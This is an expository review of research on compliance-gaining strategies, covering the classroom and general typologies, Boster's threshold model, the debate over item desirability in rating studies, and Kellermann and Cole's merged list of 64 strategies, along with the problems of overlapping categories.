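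- *peer modeling* ("Your friends do it")
- *teacher feedback* ("I need to know you understand")

The full list separates techniques by several properties at once. *Reward from teacher* and *reward from others* differ in who provides the reward, while *immediate reward* and *deferred reward* differ in when it arrives. A teacher who says "Your friends will be impressed when you get into college" promises a reward that is both deferred and from others. Other entries concern the teacher's authority or example. Researchers later also labeled techniques as prosocial, antisocial or neutral. They labeled "Everyone else has to do it" prosocial and "You owe me" antisocial.

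Students try to influence teachers too, but the teachers in the 1985 study reported that their students seldom used the eighteen techniques. In 1999 Golish therefore made a separate list for students. According to Claus, Golish gave 236 undergraduates four scenarios, such as asking for an extension or disputing a grade, and had them write what they would say. She dropped the fourth, asking the instructor to cancel the last exam, because the students didn't find it believable. The other three yielded nineteen techniques.

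Few of these resemble the teachers' techniques. Students complain, plead, flatter, make excuses and threaten to go to the dean. Two of the nineteen depend on where the conversation takes place. *Private persuasion* means raising the matter by email or in the office, and *public persuasion* means asking in front of another student to make it harder for the instructor to refuse.

Both lists include *guilt*, but they use the label for different appeals. The teacher's version is "If you don't, others will be hurt", while the student's is a warning that the class will do worse on the test if the instructor doesn't postpone it. Anyone who used the two lists to compare how often teachers and students appeal to guilt would therefore be counting different things.

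### The lists side by side

Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole merged earlier lists into a single list of 64 strategies, which *Kellerman and Cole's 64 Compliance-gaining Strategies* reproduces for a general audience. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) proposed seven strategies divided into 42 techniques and asked 164 people in Britain how they perceived them.

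The table compares the main schemes from 1967 to 1985. The last four columns show whether each list has its own category for plain requests, reasons, hints and deceit. Where the entry is "No", a coder could often still force such a message into another category.

The two schemes that came from existing theory or existing lists have no category for a plain request. This makes sense because a theory of power is meant to explain why a target gives in, and someone who simply asks offers the target nothing for the theory to explain. Lists built by asking people what they do often include plain requests, but not always. The classroom list came from students and teachers but has no category for plain requests, hints or deceit, possibly because the researchers set out to extend a list of power strategies. Kipnis and his colleagues found direct requests in the accounts they collected but lost the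 category when they reduced the list.

| List | Source of items | Categories | Basis of division | Requests | Reasons | Hints | Deceit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marwell and Schmitt (1967) | Earlier theory | 16 | Mixed, mainly what the persuader appeals to | No | Partly, as predicted outcomes | No | No |
| Falbo (1977) | 141 essays on getting one's way | 16 | Mixed, then mapped on two dimensions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
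| Kipnis and colleagues (1980) | 165 accounts of incidents at work | 8 | Which tactics the same people use | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cody and colleagues (1980) | Strategies people wrote for three situations | 4, plus 1 in negotiation | Similarity, as participants judged it | Shared with reasons | Shared with requests | No | No, but *manipulation* is close |
| Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin (1981) | Open-ended answers to persuasive situations | 14 | Mixed, including outcomes, openness and truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
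| Wheeless and colleagues (1983) | Existing lists | 3 | Kind of power | No | Partly, as predicted outcomes | No | No |
| Rule and colleagues (1985) | Methods people listed for nine goals | 5 groups | Mixed, arranged by order of use | Yes | No separate group | No separate group | No separate group |
| Kearney and colleagues (1985) | Students' lists, then teachers' | 18, later 22 | Mixed, including source and timing of reward | No | Partly, as predicted outcomes | No | No |

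## What people's ratings of the strategies measured

Researchers who studied how people choose between strategies usually used the selection method, with questionnaires like the one from 1967, and seldom observed actual persuasion. *Item Desirability Effects in Compliance-Gaining Research* (Burleson, Wilson and colleagues, 1988) reports that this method was much more common than the construction method, in which people write their own messages.

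With the selection method, a class of students can rate 64 messages in one sitting, and they all react to the same words. Nobody has to code the answers, because whoever wrote the questionnaire has already decided which message is a threat and which is a promise. A researcher who collects people's own messages has to train coders, who may disagree.

A rating can mean several things. Suppose a man imagines telling his sister "If you don't lend me the car, I'll tell Mum about the party" and ticks "very unlikely". He may be flattering himself, or he may object only to this particular threat and be quite ready to say "Then I'm not doing the dishes." Researchers spent about a decade arguing over what such ratings measured.

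### The 1977 study of four situations

In 1977, Gerald Miller, Franklin Boster, Michael Roloff and David Seibold adapted the 1967 questionnaire to find out whether people choose different strategies in different situations. Their four situations differed in whether the persuader and target were close and whether their relationship would last. The 168 respondents were students at a state university and a community college in the Midwest, and army recruiters taking a college extension course. For each situation, they rated how likely they were to use each of sixteen messages, on an eight-point scale where 8 meant extremely likely.

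For each of the sixteen strategies, the average rating differed significantly between situations, but the size and direction of the difference varied from strategy to strategy. The results did not support the idea that people avoid threats with those they are close to because a threat could damage the relationship. Nor did they support the idea that people avoid threats with anyone they will keep meeting, who would have many chances to retaliate.

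A factor analysis of the 64 messages then produced eight factors that didn't match the strategies. Some messages grouped with others from the same situation, and some grouped in no obvious way. Miller et al. concluded that a general typology was improbable. If they were right, a finding about promises between spouses might not apply to promises between strangers, and researchers would lose their main reason for sorting messages into strategies.

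Boster was one of the four authors, but in his dissertation the same year he explained the results quite differently.

### One threshold for every message

Boster assumed that a persuader guesses how a message will make the target feel before deciding whether to use it. Every message then has a place on a single scale, which runs from messages that would hurt or enrage the target to messages that would please them. Each persuader also has a point on this scale below which they won't go, which he called the ethical threshold. If Aᵢ is the expected emotional impact of message i, and Tₚ is the threshold of person p, the rule is:

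person p uses message i if Aᵢ > Tₚ, and otherwise rejects it

Under this rule, anyone who would use a given message would also use every message that is more pleasant. Real answers are never so tidy. Boster suggested that this is because a short message is ambiguous and the persuader can't be sure how the target will take it. He therefore added a random error to the expected impact. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the rule becomes:

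probability that person p uses message i = Φ(Aᵢ − Tₚ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. One unit on the scale is one standard deviation of the error. The probability is 0.5 when a message is at a person's threshold, 0.84 when it is one unit above, and 0.16 when it is one unit below.

Suppose Ruth has a threshold of −1 and Sam, who is more scrupulous, has a threshold of 1. Both find a compliment with an impact of 2 acceptable. Ruth is almost certain to use it, and Sam's probability of using it is 0.84. Both find an insult with an impact of −2 unappealing, with a probability of 0.16 for Ruth and almost zero for Sam. For a reminder of an old favour, with an impact of 0, the probability is 0.84 for Ruth and 0.16 for Sam. The reminder distinguishes Ruth from Sam far better than the compliment or the insult.

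### How one dimension can look like several

Factor analysis works from correlations, and on Boster's model the correlation between two messages depends heavily on how acceptable each one is. Imagine a hundred people who follow the simple rule, without error. Ninety would use a compliment, eighty a promise, twenty a guilt trip and ten a threat. A single threshold governs every answer, so the ten who would use the threat would also use the other three messages. These are the correlations:

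| | Compliment | Promise | Guilt trip | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliment | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Promise | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Guilt trip | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Threat | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

These people differ in just one respect, but someone who saw only this table would conclude that there are two factors, perhaps "friendliness" and "hostility". The compliment and the threat hardly correlate because 80 of the 90 people who accept the compliment reject the threat, so knowing that somebody accepts the compliment does little to predict what they think of threats.

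The same problem occurs in exams, where questions can group by difficulty even if they all test the same ability. Test designers call these groups difficulty factors. Boster argued that the five factors of 1967 and the eight of 1977 arose this way.

To check, he ranked the 64 messages in each study by average use, divided them into four equal groups, and plotted people's use of each group against their total score. The curves bent where the model predicted. In the harshest group, people with below-average totals rejected the messages completely, and only those above the average differed. In the mildest group, nearly everyone above the average accepted the messages, and the differences were among people below it.

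Strategies also correlated less strongly the further apart their average ratings were. In the 1967 data, *threat* correlated at 0.60 with *aversive stimulation*, which was almost as unpopular, but at only 0.19 with *positive expertise*, the most popular strategy. Ten years later, Hunter and Boster reanalysed data from three studies and again concluded that the multiple factors were spurious and a single dimension fitted the data.

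The model doesn't fit perfectly. In the 1967 data, *positive expertise* was closer in average rating to *liking* than to *negative expertise*, so the model predicts a higher correlation with *liking*, but it correlated at 0.37 with *liking* and 0.52 with *negative expertise*. In the 1977 data, the two esteem strategies correlated at 0.73, higher than either did with strategies whose average ratings were just as close. Apparently, students who favored one appeal to other people's opinions tended to favor the other. So harshness explains much of the pattern, but what the persuader appeals to also seems to matter.

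Boster placed the messages on a scale by how willing people were to use them, then interpreted the scale as emotional impact. Nobody in these studies rated how a message would make the target feel. His guess is sensible because the scale runs from helpful advice to punishment, but the same ratings would fit a scale of politeness, or of how bad the respondent would look for using the message.

### Narrow and wide strategies

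The two studies used different rating scales, so Boster converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 100, with 100 as the greatest willingness to use a message. His table has what look like two misprints for the 1977 study: 50.16 for *positive expertise* and 23.58 for *aversive stimulation*. The raw averages, 5.21 and 3.00 on the eight-point scale, convert to 60.1 and 28.6. These are the corrected values for the strategies at the extremes of either study, plus *promise* and *altruism*:

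| Strategy | Marwell and Schmitt | Miller et al. |
|---|---|---|
| Positive expertise | 72.0 | 60.1 |
| Liking | 61.8 | 62.7 |
| Positive altercasting | 52.4 | 62.1 |
| Promise | 38.0 | 58.6 |
| Altruism | 30.4 | 61.3 |
| Negative esteem | 21.0 | 26.4 |
| Aversive stimulation | 18.4 | 28.6 |
| Threat | 17.2 | 45.9 |

The values in the two studies correlated at 0.69. Most strategies kept roughly the same rank, but *threat* rose from last to seventh, *altruism* rose from ninth to third, and *promise* also rose. Boster reported a correlation of 0.85 with these three left out.

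Boster thought the ratings differed because the two teams wrote very different threats. It seems unlikely that Americans became so much fonder of threats in ten years. A threat can be as mild as "I won't fix dinner tonight" or as serious as "I want a divorce." Promises vary just as much, from a sister's offer of a hug to a genie's offer of a palace and eternal life. Esteem messages vary less, because they all say that people will think better or worse of the target.

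He called the standard deviation of a strategy's message values its *strategy width*. Researchers who each write four messages for a narrow strategy will get about the same average, but for a wide strategy the average depends on which four messages come to mind.

The evidence on exactly which strategies are wide is weak. The three that moved most had an average width of 16.0 within the studies, against 12.3 for the rest, which is a difference in the expected direction but not a big one. Four messages also give only a very rough estimate of spread. If their standard deviation is 2, the true width could plausibly be anything from 1.1 to 7.3. With 608 students, the study can measure precisely how willing students are to use those four threats, but four threats are still too few for a precise estimate of the width.

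Width also gives a way to ask whether the strategies are useful categories at all. If a strategy label carried no information about how willing people are to use a message, promises would vary as much among themselves as messages in general do, and every strategy would have the same average. Boster compared the variance between the strategies' averages in the 1977 data, 160.26, with the typical variance within a strategy, which was the square of 11.5, or 132.25:

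η² = 160.26 / (160.26 + 132.25) = 0.55

This statistic, eta squared, is the share of the total variance that a classification accounts for. A message's strategy accounts for 55 percent of the variance in how willing people were, on average, to use the message. The true figure is probably a little lower, at about half the variance, because averages based on four messages differ partly by chance.

The strategy labels account for about half of the variance in the ratings, which is respectable for a list that its makers called preliminary. But this doesn't show that all sixteen distinctions are necessary. *Moral appeal* and *negative self-feeling* had almost identical averages in the 1977 study, so merging them would barely change the figure. The rest of the variance is within the strategies, and a researcher who records only the label will miss it.

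### Situations and people

Wide strategies also make it harder to compare situations. In both studies, each situation had its own set of messages. If people use threats more readily on a spouse than on a stranger, the reason may be the relationship or a milder threat in the spouse situation. In the 1977 study, each of the four authors wrote the messages for one situation, so differences between situations could also reflect their different ideas of a suitable threat.

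Boster reasoned that a situation that changed how far people would go should shift their threshold, raising or lowering their willingness to use all the strategies together. He therefore added up each respondent's sixteen ratings for each situation. The totals could range from 16 to 128, but the averages for the four situations ranged only from 57.5 to 68.5. Intimacy accounted for 1 percent of the variance in the totals, the length of the relationship for less than 1 percent, and the combination of the two for 8 percent.

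Much of that 8 percent came from one strategy, *threat*. The situation accounted for 48 percent of the variance in ratings of threats, but typically only 3 percent for other strategies. When he removed *threat*, the 8 percent fell to 4. The remaining differences between situations were about as large as he estimated would arise just because some messages happened to be harsher than others.

In the 1967 data, students were more willing to use the messages when the persuader could claim to be acting for the target's own good, such as when a father wants his son to study. Their average total was 33.1 out of 80 in the two situations of this kind and 25.7 in the two where only the persuader stood to gain. This difference accounted for 13 percent of the variance, more than Boster could attribute to the wording of the messages. He cited the Spanish Inquisition and the Salem witch-hunts as examples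 of how far people will go for somebody else's good.

However, he came up with this explanation after seeing the situations' scores, and with only two situations on each side, many other explanations are possible. For example, a father has authority over his son as well as good intentions. The finding needed a test with new situations, preferably ones where the persuader has no authority and only the target benefits.

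Differences between people were much larger than differences between situations. People's general willingness to use the messages accounted for 53 percent of the variance in the 1967 totals and 67 percent in the 1977 totals. This makes it very hard to accept Marwell and Schmitt's view that there were no significant individual differences.

Boster also looked for a personality trait that would predict a person's threshold. He, Edmund Kaminski and Steven McDermott had asked 138 people to rate messages for six situations and to complete a test of Machiavellianism, the readiness to manipulate others. Willingness to use the messages correlated at only 0.18 with the overall test score, but at 0.35 with one of the several attitudes the test covered. Boster called this attitude negativism, a belief that other people are vicious or lazy. He estimated that the correlation with negativism would be 0.53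 if the measures were perfectly reliable.

He suggested that cynics think they have to be as unscrupulous as everyone else. But the cynics had also just agreed in writing that everybody has a vicious streak, so they may simply mind less about giving answers that make them look bad.

The two attitudes closest to dishonesty and distrust barely correlated with the ratings. Boster suggested that the correlation for dishonesty might be weak because the list had no strategy for lying or withholding information.

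*Situational influences on the selection of compliance-gaining messages (1985)* also found that situations had few effects, all of them small. It tested the six situational features that Michael Cody and Margaret McLaughlin had identified five years earlier, plus a seventh. One study used imaginary situations, as usual. In the other, participants recalled a real occasion when they had tried to persuade someone. This makes it harder to blame the weak effects entirely on imaginary situations, although people's memories of how they behaved may be flattering too.

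It is strange that the situation matters so little, since most people don't talk to their landlord the way they talk to their children. Either people vary their language less than they think, or the ratings don't capture much of the variation.

### The dispute over desirability

Burleson and colleagues blamed the ratings, arguing that people reading a list of messages mark the ones that sound socially acceptable and reject the others, largely regardless of the situation. They called this the *item desirability effect*. A student who reads "I'll ground you" recognises it as something one shouldn't say, and may reject it for that reason before thinking about the boy and his homework.

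Burleson and colleagues tested this in seven studies, using both the 1967 list and Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin's list. Ratings of how socially appropriate each strategy was accurately predicted how likely people said they were to use it. The likelihood ratings were also fairly unreliable. Social desirability had much less influence when people wrote their own messages. Burleson and colleagues advised researchers to stop using the checklists.

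A strong link between appropriateness and people's ratings doesn't by itself show that they are misreporting what they would do. Rudeness is one reason people actually avoid some messages. If appropriateness guides what they say to their neighbours, it should predict honest ratings as well as dishonest ones.

Burleson and colleagues' explanation closely resembles Boster's model. Boster's model says people reject messages that would upset the target, while Burleson and colleagues say people reject messages that would make them look bad to whoever reads the questionnaire. Both explanations predict that people will reject threats and accept friendly advice, so it is hard to tell which is right using the 1967 list. A better test would be a message that pleases the target but makes the respondent look bad, such as telling the boss that his terrible speech was brilliant. People should accept it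 if their ratings depend on the target's feelings, and reject it if their ratings depend on how they will look.

The comparison with people's own messages is stronger evidence for a bias. If people avoid harsh messages in life as much as their ratings suggest, desirability should influence the messages they write about as much as it influences their ratings, but it influenced the messages less. Having people write messages instead of using a checklist removes one source of error. However, someone writing to an imaginary landlord is still writing for a researcher, and coders may not be able to apply the categories to the thousands of words that people write.

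The poor reliability could come from careless answering or from broadly defined strategies. A person who accepts one promise and rejects another looks inconsistent if the researcher treats both as measures of a general willingness to make promises, but they may have had good reasons for distinguishing the two.

Hunter, Boster and Seibold each published a reply in the same journal later in 1988, and Burleson and Wilson answered them. Hunter's title called the social desirability hypothesis a failure, while Burleson and Wilson's said that item desirability was still undesirable. The exchange evidently didn't resolve their disagreement.

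A later comparison was more favorable to ratings. *The Impact of Situational Dimensions on Compliance-Resisting Strategies* (O'Hair, Cody and O'Hair, 1991) examined how people refuse requests, using both ratings and messages that people composed. The situation had similar effects under both methods for three types of refusal: negotiating, giving a justification and being nice about the other person. For example, both methods showed that people were nice more often when they were close to the person asking.

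So ratings can reflect the influence of a situation, at least sometimes. But refusing is a different task from asking, and these kinds of refusal are all fairly respectable. A bias towards acceptable answers would affect the ratings more if the list included threats and punishment.

### Which scores match what people say

The same ratings can also lead to different results depending on whether a researcher scores the messages individually, in groups, or as a single total (which Boster's model would justify). Someone who accepts every mild message and rejects every harsh one may have the same total as someone who is lukewarm about all of them, even though the two would treat people noticeably differently.

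*Compliance-Gaining Message Selection* found that only one of the three kinds of score matched what people actually said. This is a more demanding test than whether the factors are tidy, since a score can be perfectly consistent and still be unrelated to what people say. Whether the same ratings are informative about behaviour can therefore depend on how researchers add them up.

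## The case that the lists are incoherent and incomplete

In the dispute over ratings, researchers mostly took the strategies for granted. They argued about what it meant when a student refused to use a threat, but seldom about whether the message was a threat. In *Classifying Compliance Gaining Messages: Taxonomic Disorder and Strategic Confusion*, a 1994 article in *Communication Theory*, Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole criticised the published lists as incoherent and incomplete. They also merged them into the list of 64 strategies.

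### Merging the lists

Merging lists means deciding which entries are the same strategy under different names. Kellermann and Cole had been doing this since at least 1991, when they wrote an unpublished integration of the strategies in the research literature. According to *Kellerman and Cole's 64 Compliance-gaining Strategies*, a page on the website Changing Minds, they started from over 820 strategies. *ISIS′ grammar of persuasion of hatred* (Fanani, Setiawan and colleagues, 2020) gives the same figure, though it may have been taken from the website. If the figure is right, each of the 64 replaced about thirteen older strategies on average.

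Since 820 entries make 335,790 pairs, anyone merging them needs a rule for what counts as the same strategy. Boster had suggested that one category belongs under another if every possible message in the narrower category also fits the definition of the broader one. If this is true in both directions, the two names are synonyms. The teachers' technique *reward from teacher* belongs under *promise* but is not a synonym for it, because every such message is a promise but not every promise comes from a teacher.

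Strategies that only partly overlap are harder to combine. "How can you say no after I nursed you through the flu?" appeals to both *debt* and *guilt*, but each strategy also covers messages that the other doesn't. Merging the two produces a vaguer category, while keeping both leaves the overlap. A better merger can't avoid this choice, because the strategies already overlapped in the older lists.

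### Where the published examples come from

Fanani and colleagues used the 64 strategies to analyse an Islamic State propaganda article and printed the whole list with an example for each strategy. Several of the examples closely match ones on Changing Minds, so they probably aren't Kellermann and Cole's own. That makes them weaker evidence of what the two meant by each strategy's name.

On the website, the persuader in the *Benefit for Others* example doesn't want the thing for themselves, "it's for my son". Fanani and colleagues have the same sentence with "child" in place of "son". In the website's example of *Disclaimer About Target*, the persuader knows that the target may not want to help but has to ask anyway, while in the published table the target may not have time. The website's example of *Benefit for You* is that hard work now will lead to college and a good job, and the table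 has almost the same sentence without the job.

The website cites the 1994 article but doesn't attribute these examples to it. Both sets could come from the article, but the simpler explanation is that Fanani and colleagues adapted the website's examples. So the examples show how later readers understood the categories, and any mistakes in them may not be Kellermann and Cole's.

### Unclear definitions

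*Positive expertise* offers a reward that comes from "the nature of things", but it is hard to say what that phrase excludes. In the 1967 questionnaire, the father tells his son he could get an exciting job, but an employer would have to think well enough of the son to offer it. Excluding rewards that depend on other people's decisions would rule out the father's own message, while including them makes it hard to see why the approval of friends shouldn't count too.

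Boster's example of a father who tells his son that friends would be proud of good maths marks fits *positive expertise* as well as *positive esteem*, because the friends' pride would follow naturally from the marks. If *positive expertise* is read this broadly, it covers nearly every *positive esteem* message. It also covers nearly every *positive self-feeling* message, since the boy's own pride would follow just as naturally.

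Boster thought that further research could clarify the strategies until they were truly exclusive. A short rule would be enough for this example, such as using *positive expertise* only if the message doesn't mention anybody's opinions or feelings. But Marwell and Schmitt gave no such rule, so each team of coders has to invent one. One team might count the maths message as esteem and another as expertise, and both could report excellent agreement between their own coders.

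### Examples that don't match their definitions

Coders often rely on examples when a definition is unclear, which helps only if the examples fit. In the 1967 typology, *negative expertise* means that the nature of things will punish the target for not complying. In the example, a father tells Dick that without good grades he won't get into college or find a good job. Strictly speaking, Dick would be missing a reward rather than being punished. Coders might therefore disagree about whether "You'll miss a great film if you stay at home" counts, because it fits the example but arguably not the definition.

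The mismatches in Fanani and colleagues' table are larger. Their example of *aversive stimulation* is someone shouting at the target to go at once, but in 1967 the strategy meant punishing the target continuously until they complied. Their *bargaining* example makes staying friends conditional on compliance, which most people would call a threat. Their example of *not seek compliance* is an order to stop asking questions and just do it.

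Some of these may just be translation problems, since the researchers work in Indonesia and the English is sometimes awkward. But a coder who learned the categories from this table would apply them differently from one trained on the 1967 definitions.

### One name for two strategies, two names for one

The name *esteem* changed its meaning between lists. Marwell and Schmitt used it for appeals to other people's opinions of the target, such as "Your family will be proud of you". Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin used it for appeals to the target's opinion of himself, such as "You'll be proud of yourself", which Marwell and Schmitt had called *self-feeling*. Someone who looked up "esteem" in both literatures would therefore be comparing two different strategies.

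*Altruism* is confusing in another way, because the lists use it more narrowly than ordinary English does. An appeal to altruism ordinarily asks people to help others, such as the homeless. On the 1967 list, it meant "I need this badly, so do it for me". The list of 64 puts the appeal for the homeless under *benefit (other)*. It seems to keep the narrower meaning of *altruism*, since the published example is someone who is confused and asks for help. A new coder who relied on the names alone would probably misclassify both appeals.

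Differences in naming would be a minor nuisance if each category on one list had an exact equivalent on the others. A researcher could then translate between lists with a dictionary. The father's message about college shows why this doesn't work. Going by the definitions, it would fall into these categories:

| List | Category for the father's message | Another message in the same category |
|---|---|---|
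| Marwell and Schmitt | *Positive expertise* | "Put a coat on and you'll be warm." |
| Falbo | *Reason* | "The other road is quicker at this time of day." |
| Kipnis and colleagues | *Rationality* | "These figures show why we need another driver." |
| Cody and colleagues | *Direct-rational* | "Could you move your car? I can't get out." |
| Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin | *Allurement*, or possibly *explanation* | "Your friends will love you in that suit." |
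| Wheeless and colleagues | Appeals to what the target expects to happen | "I'll pay you on Friday." |
| Kearney and colleagues | *Deferred reward* | "If you finish these, we'll have a party in June." |
| Kellermann and Cole | *Benefit (target)*, or possibly *expertise (positive)* | "Come out tonight, you'll enjoy it." |

The messages in the last column have little in common. On the 1967 list, the offers of money and a party would be promises, the remark about the suit would be *positive esteem*, and the request about the car would have no obvious place. "Positive expertise" therefore can't be translated as "rationality" or "deferred reward", even though the father's message fits all three.

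A message may also fit two categories on the same list. On Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin's list, a message that cites a good consequence is *allurement*, but a good consequence is also a reason for complying, which makes the message *explanation*. On the merged list, the published example of *expertise (positive)* recommends a trip to Bali because the island is spectacular. That is also a benefit to the target, and the example doesn't show how the two categories differ.

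*Benefit for You* broadens the category further. In one of its examples, a person who wants company at a club says they'll be much nicer to be with afterwards. This reward comes from the persuader, so on the 1967 list it would be a promise. The page also advises readers to look for some benefit to the target even when a request is mostly for the reader's own benefit. Messages that follow this advice will fit *benefit (self)* and *benefit (target)* equally well.

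### Several bases of division at once

The 1967 list already mixed what the persuader appeals to with what the persuader does. The list of 64 inherited the bases of all the lists that went into it, and its categories record many different properties:

| Property | Categories on the list of 64 |
|---|---|
| Who gains if the target complies | *Benefit (self)*, *benefit (target)*, *benefit (other)* |
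| The form of words | *Direct request*, *suggest*, *why not?* |
| The persuader's tone | *Positive affect*, *negative affect* |
| Who else is involved | *Audience-use*, *third party* |
| Whether the message is truthful | *Deceit* |
| Whether the persuader has asked before | *Persistence* |
| What the persuader apologises for or plays down | Six disclaimers, including *disclaimer (time)* and *disclaimer (task)* |

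Suppose a student emails a lecturer for the third time and writes, "I know you're busy, but could you extend the deadline? My laptop was stolen." The student made up the theft. The email counts as a *direct request*, a *disclaimer (target)*, *persistence* and *deceit*, so four coders could each correctly give it a different label.

Some double labels disappear if coders divide the message into smaller pieces. "You always have good ideas. Could you help me with this puzzle?" is a *compliment* followed by a *direct request*, which a coder can separate at the full stop. Dividing the student's email would separate the disclaimer from the request, but each piece would still also count as *persistence*, because the whole email is the third attempt.

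A single list suits such material badly. For example, a scheme might record only who gains (the persuader, the target or someone else), whether the persuader has asked before, whether anyone is watching and whether the message is truthful. The answers can combine in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways. A plain list of the answers would need only 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 names, but every message would fit four of them, so coders who had to pick one would lose the other three answers.

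The list of 64 strategies often names only one of the alternatives. It has *deceit* but no category for honesty, and *persistence* but none for a first attempt. Honest first attempts don't seem to need a name, but leaving them out means that a coder who labels the student's email a *direct request* hasn't recorded whether the student was lying.

### Overlap in practice

Fanani and colleagues applied these categories to an article from the magazine *Rumiyah* that urged readers to hate and kill non-Muslims. They divided the article into main clauses, worked out the function of each, such as stating an opinion or quoting someone, and matched these functions to Kellermann and Cole's strategies. They found six: *nature of situation*, *authority appeal*, *duty*, *logical empirical*, *assertion* and *moral appeal*.

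The same passage often fits more than one of the six categories. Fanani and colleagues treat quotations from God and the Prophet as both *authority appeal* and *duty*. They first classify quotations from Muslim scholars as *logical empirical*, because these give the argument a scholarly basis, but later include the scholars among the powerful authorities whose words make a quotation an *authority appeal*. They also note that an assertion is often an indirect appeal to authority.

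None of this undermines their main observation that the magazine regularly backed up its own opinions and orders with quotations. A reader can check that against the text without using the 64 strategies. The count of six strategies is much less reliable, because a second analyst who treated *duty* and *assertion* as part of *authority appeal* would find four, and one who added *value appeal* and *invoke norm* would find eight.

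### Missing items and missing stopping points

The simplest complaint about completeness is that each list leaves out things people obviously do. The 1967 list lacks plain requests. Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin's list includes them but has no category for getting help from a third party.

A more serious objection than any missing item is that, without a principle for dividing strategies into types, the makers of a list can't know when it is complete. They can easily add missing items, but they still can't tell whether the longer list is complete.

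Four of the 1967 pairs are distinguished by where a good or bad consequence comes from, and they show the difference that having a basis for classification makes. The possible sources can be divided into the persuader, the target, other people, and no person at all. These four cover every case, and since each consequence can be good or bad, there are eight combinations to fill.

The 1967 strategies include at least one for each of the eight categories, but the ones involving other people deal only with those people's opinions. If Dick's father says "Your grandmother will give you $50 for every A", the reward comes from another person and isn't an opinion. It isn't a *promise* from the father, and it fits *positive expertise* only on the very broad reading. So we can find this gap from the basis without collecting any messages. The teachers' list happens to fill it with *reward from others*.

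Nothing similar works for the six disclaimers on the list of 64, which concern norms, the target, the persuader, other people, the task and time. A persuader could just as well play down the cost ("It's only two dollars") or the distance ("It's just round the corner"). The six names don't make clear whether these belong under *disclaimer (task)* or whether there should be eight disclaimers.

Researchers who build lists inductively do have an answer to this. They can stop when new messages no longer require new categories. There is even a way to estimate how close they are to that point, which the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for other purposes:

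chance that the next message needs a new category ≈ categories seen exactly once / messages collected

If six categories have each turned up only once in 300 messages, the chance that the next message will need a new category is about 2 percent. This estimate applies only to more messages of the same kind. New situations or respondents can still add categories, as they did for Cody and colleagues and for the classroom researchers.

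The estimate also assumes that the researchers have already decided how different two messages must be to count as different strategies. If they start separating promises of money from promises of help, more categories may have only one message, and the estimated chance may rise even though the people they studied haven't changed. So more data can show whether a particular set of categories covers the messages, but not how finely to divide the messages.

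### Whether the list of 64 does any better

Merging the lists leaves fewer strategies missing, because a strategy can be absent only if every older list lacked it or if it was lost in the merging. Plain requests, hints, deceit, reasons, audiences and third parties all have their own categories in the merged list. Fifteen of the sixteen 1967 strategies are still recognisable by name, and *positive affect* may replace the sixteenth, *liking*. Those sixteen would make up only a quarter of the merged list, which roughly indicates how much the best-known list left out.

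Even so, it is hard to say whether the list of 64 strategies is complete, because it classifies some by what the persuader appeals to and others, such as *positive affect* and *negative affect*, apparently by tone. Humour, for example, has no category. That is an omission if strategies are classified by tone, but not if they are classified by appeal, because a joke can accompany a promise, a threat or anything else.

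The overlaps are, if anything, worse. *Positive esteem* and *positive expertise* both remain, so the conflict Boster noticed in 1977 does too. His message about friends being proud of good maths marks now also fits *benefit (target)*, so it could be classified under three strategies instead of two.

*Kellerman and Cole's 64 Compliance-gaining Strategies* describes the list as an attempt at a full one that includes subtle differences between methods, unlike very short lists such as the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence. This is a fair description of its length, but Kellermann and Cole can hardly have meant the list to fix the incoherence, since they built it from the categories they were criticising. It makes more sense as an inventory of the distinctions researchers had drawn by then. An inventory can be useful even if its entries overlap, but it shouldn't be used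 to count how often people choose one strategy over another.

### Why findings from different lists can't be added up

Researchers normally get past the limits of single studies by combining them. A reviewer could pool ten small studies of how often parents appeal to their children's pride and get a better estimate than any one study could provide, but only if all ten counted the same thing.

Suppose two teams code the same 100 messages from fathers to their sons. Thirty are about college and jobs, 20 are about what friends or family will think, 10 are about the boy's own pride, 15 are threats of punishment and 25 are plain requests. One team uses the 1967 list and sets aside the requests because no category fits them, which leaves 75 messages. The other uses Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin's list and puts the messages about college and jobs and those about other people's opinions under *allurement*,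 because the consequences they describe don't come from the father.

| What the message is about | 1967 list | Share of 75 | Wiseman and Schenck-Hamlin | Share of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College and jobs | *Positive expertise* | 40% | *Allurement* | 30% |
| Other people's opinions | *Positive esteem* | 27% | *Allurement* | 20% |
| The boy's own pride | *Positive self-feeling* | 13% | *Esteem* | 10% |
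| Punishment by the father | *Threat* | 20% | *Threat* | 15% |
| Nothing, just a request | None | – | *Direct request* | 25% |

The two studies used different lists to code the same hundred messages from the same group of fathers. Esteem appeals made up 27 percent of the messages in one study and 10 percent in the other. A reviewer who had only the published reports might think there were two groups of fathers and suggest that the second cared less about appearances. Even *threat*, which both teams define in the same way, falls from 20 to 15 percent because the second list has a category for plain requests.

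If the reports also gave the number of messages set aside, she could correct the figures for *threat*. She still couldn't correct the figures for *esteem*, because the second team's report wouldn't include the number of *allurement* messages that were about other people's opinions.

Comparisons within a single study are safer because the same categories apply to both settings, so a peculiar definition doesn't necessarily create a difference between them. *Persuasion strategies for litigators and negotiators*, a thesis that uses several of the names on the list of 64, compares messages from litigation and negotiation. *This is the way things are* was more common in litigation, and *cooperation* was more common in negotiation.

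Overlap can still affect what such a result means. The thesis found no significant difference for *bargaining*, which is odd because negotiators mostly bargain. This may be because an offer to work something out together can count as either *bargaining* or *cooperation*. If coders tended to choose *cooperation*, negotiators would look more cooperative and less inclined to bargain than if coders tended to choose *bargaining*.

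Using the same list in every study would remove many of these problems, but two teams with the 1967 list can still write milder or harsher threats and score the ratings differently. To combine studies that used different lists, a reviewer would need the original messages so that she could recode them all with one set of definitions. For questionnaire studies, this may mean only a few dozen sentences, as long as someone has kept the questionnaire and the ratings for each item. For studies in which people wrote or spoke their own messages, a published table of strategy counts isn't enough.

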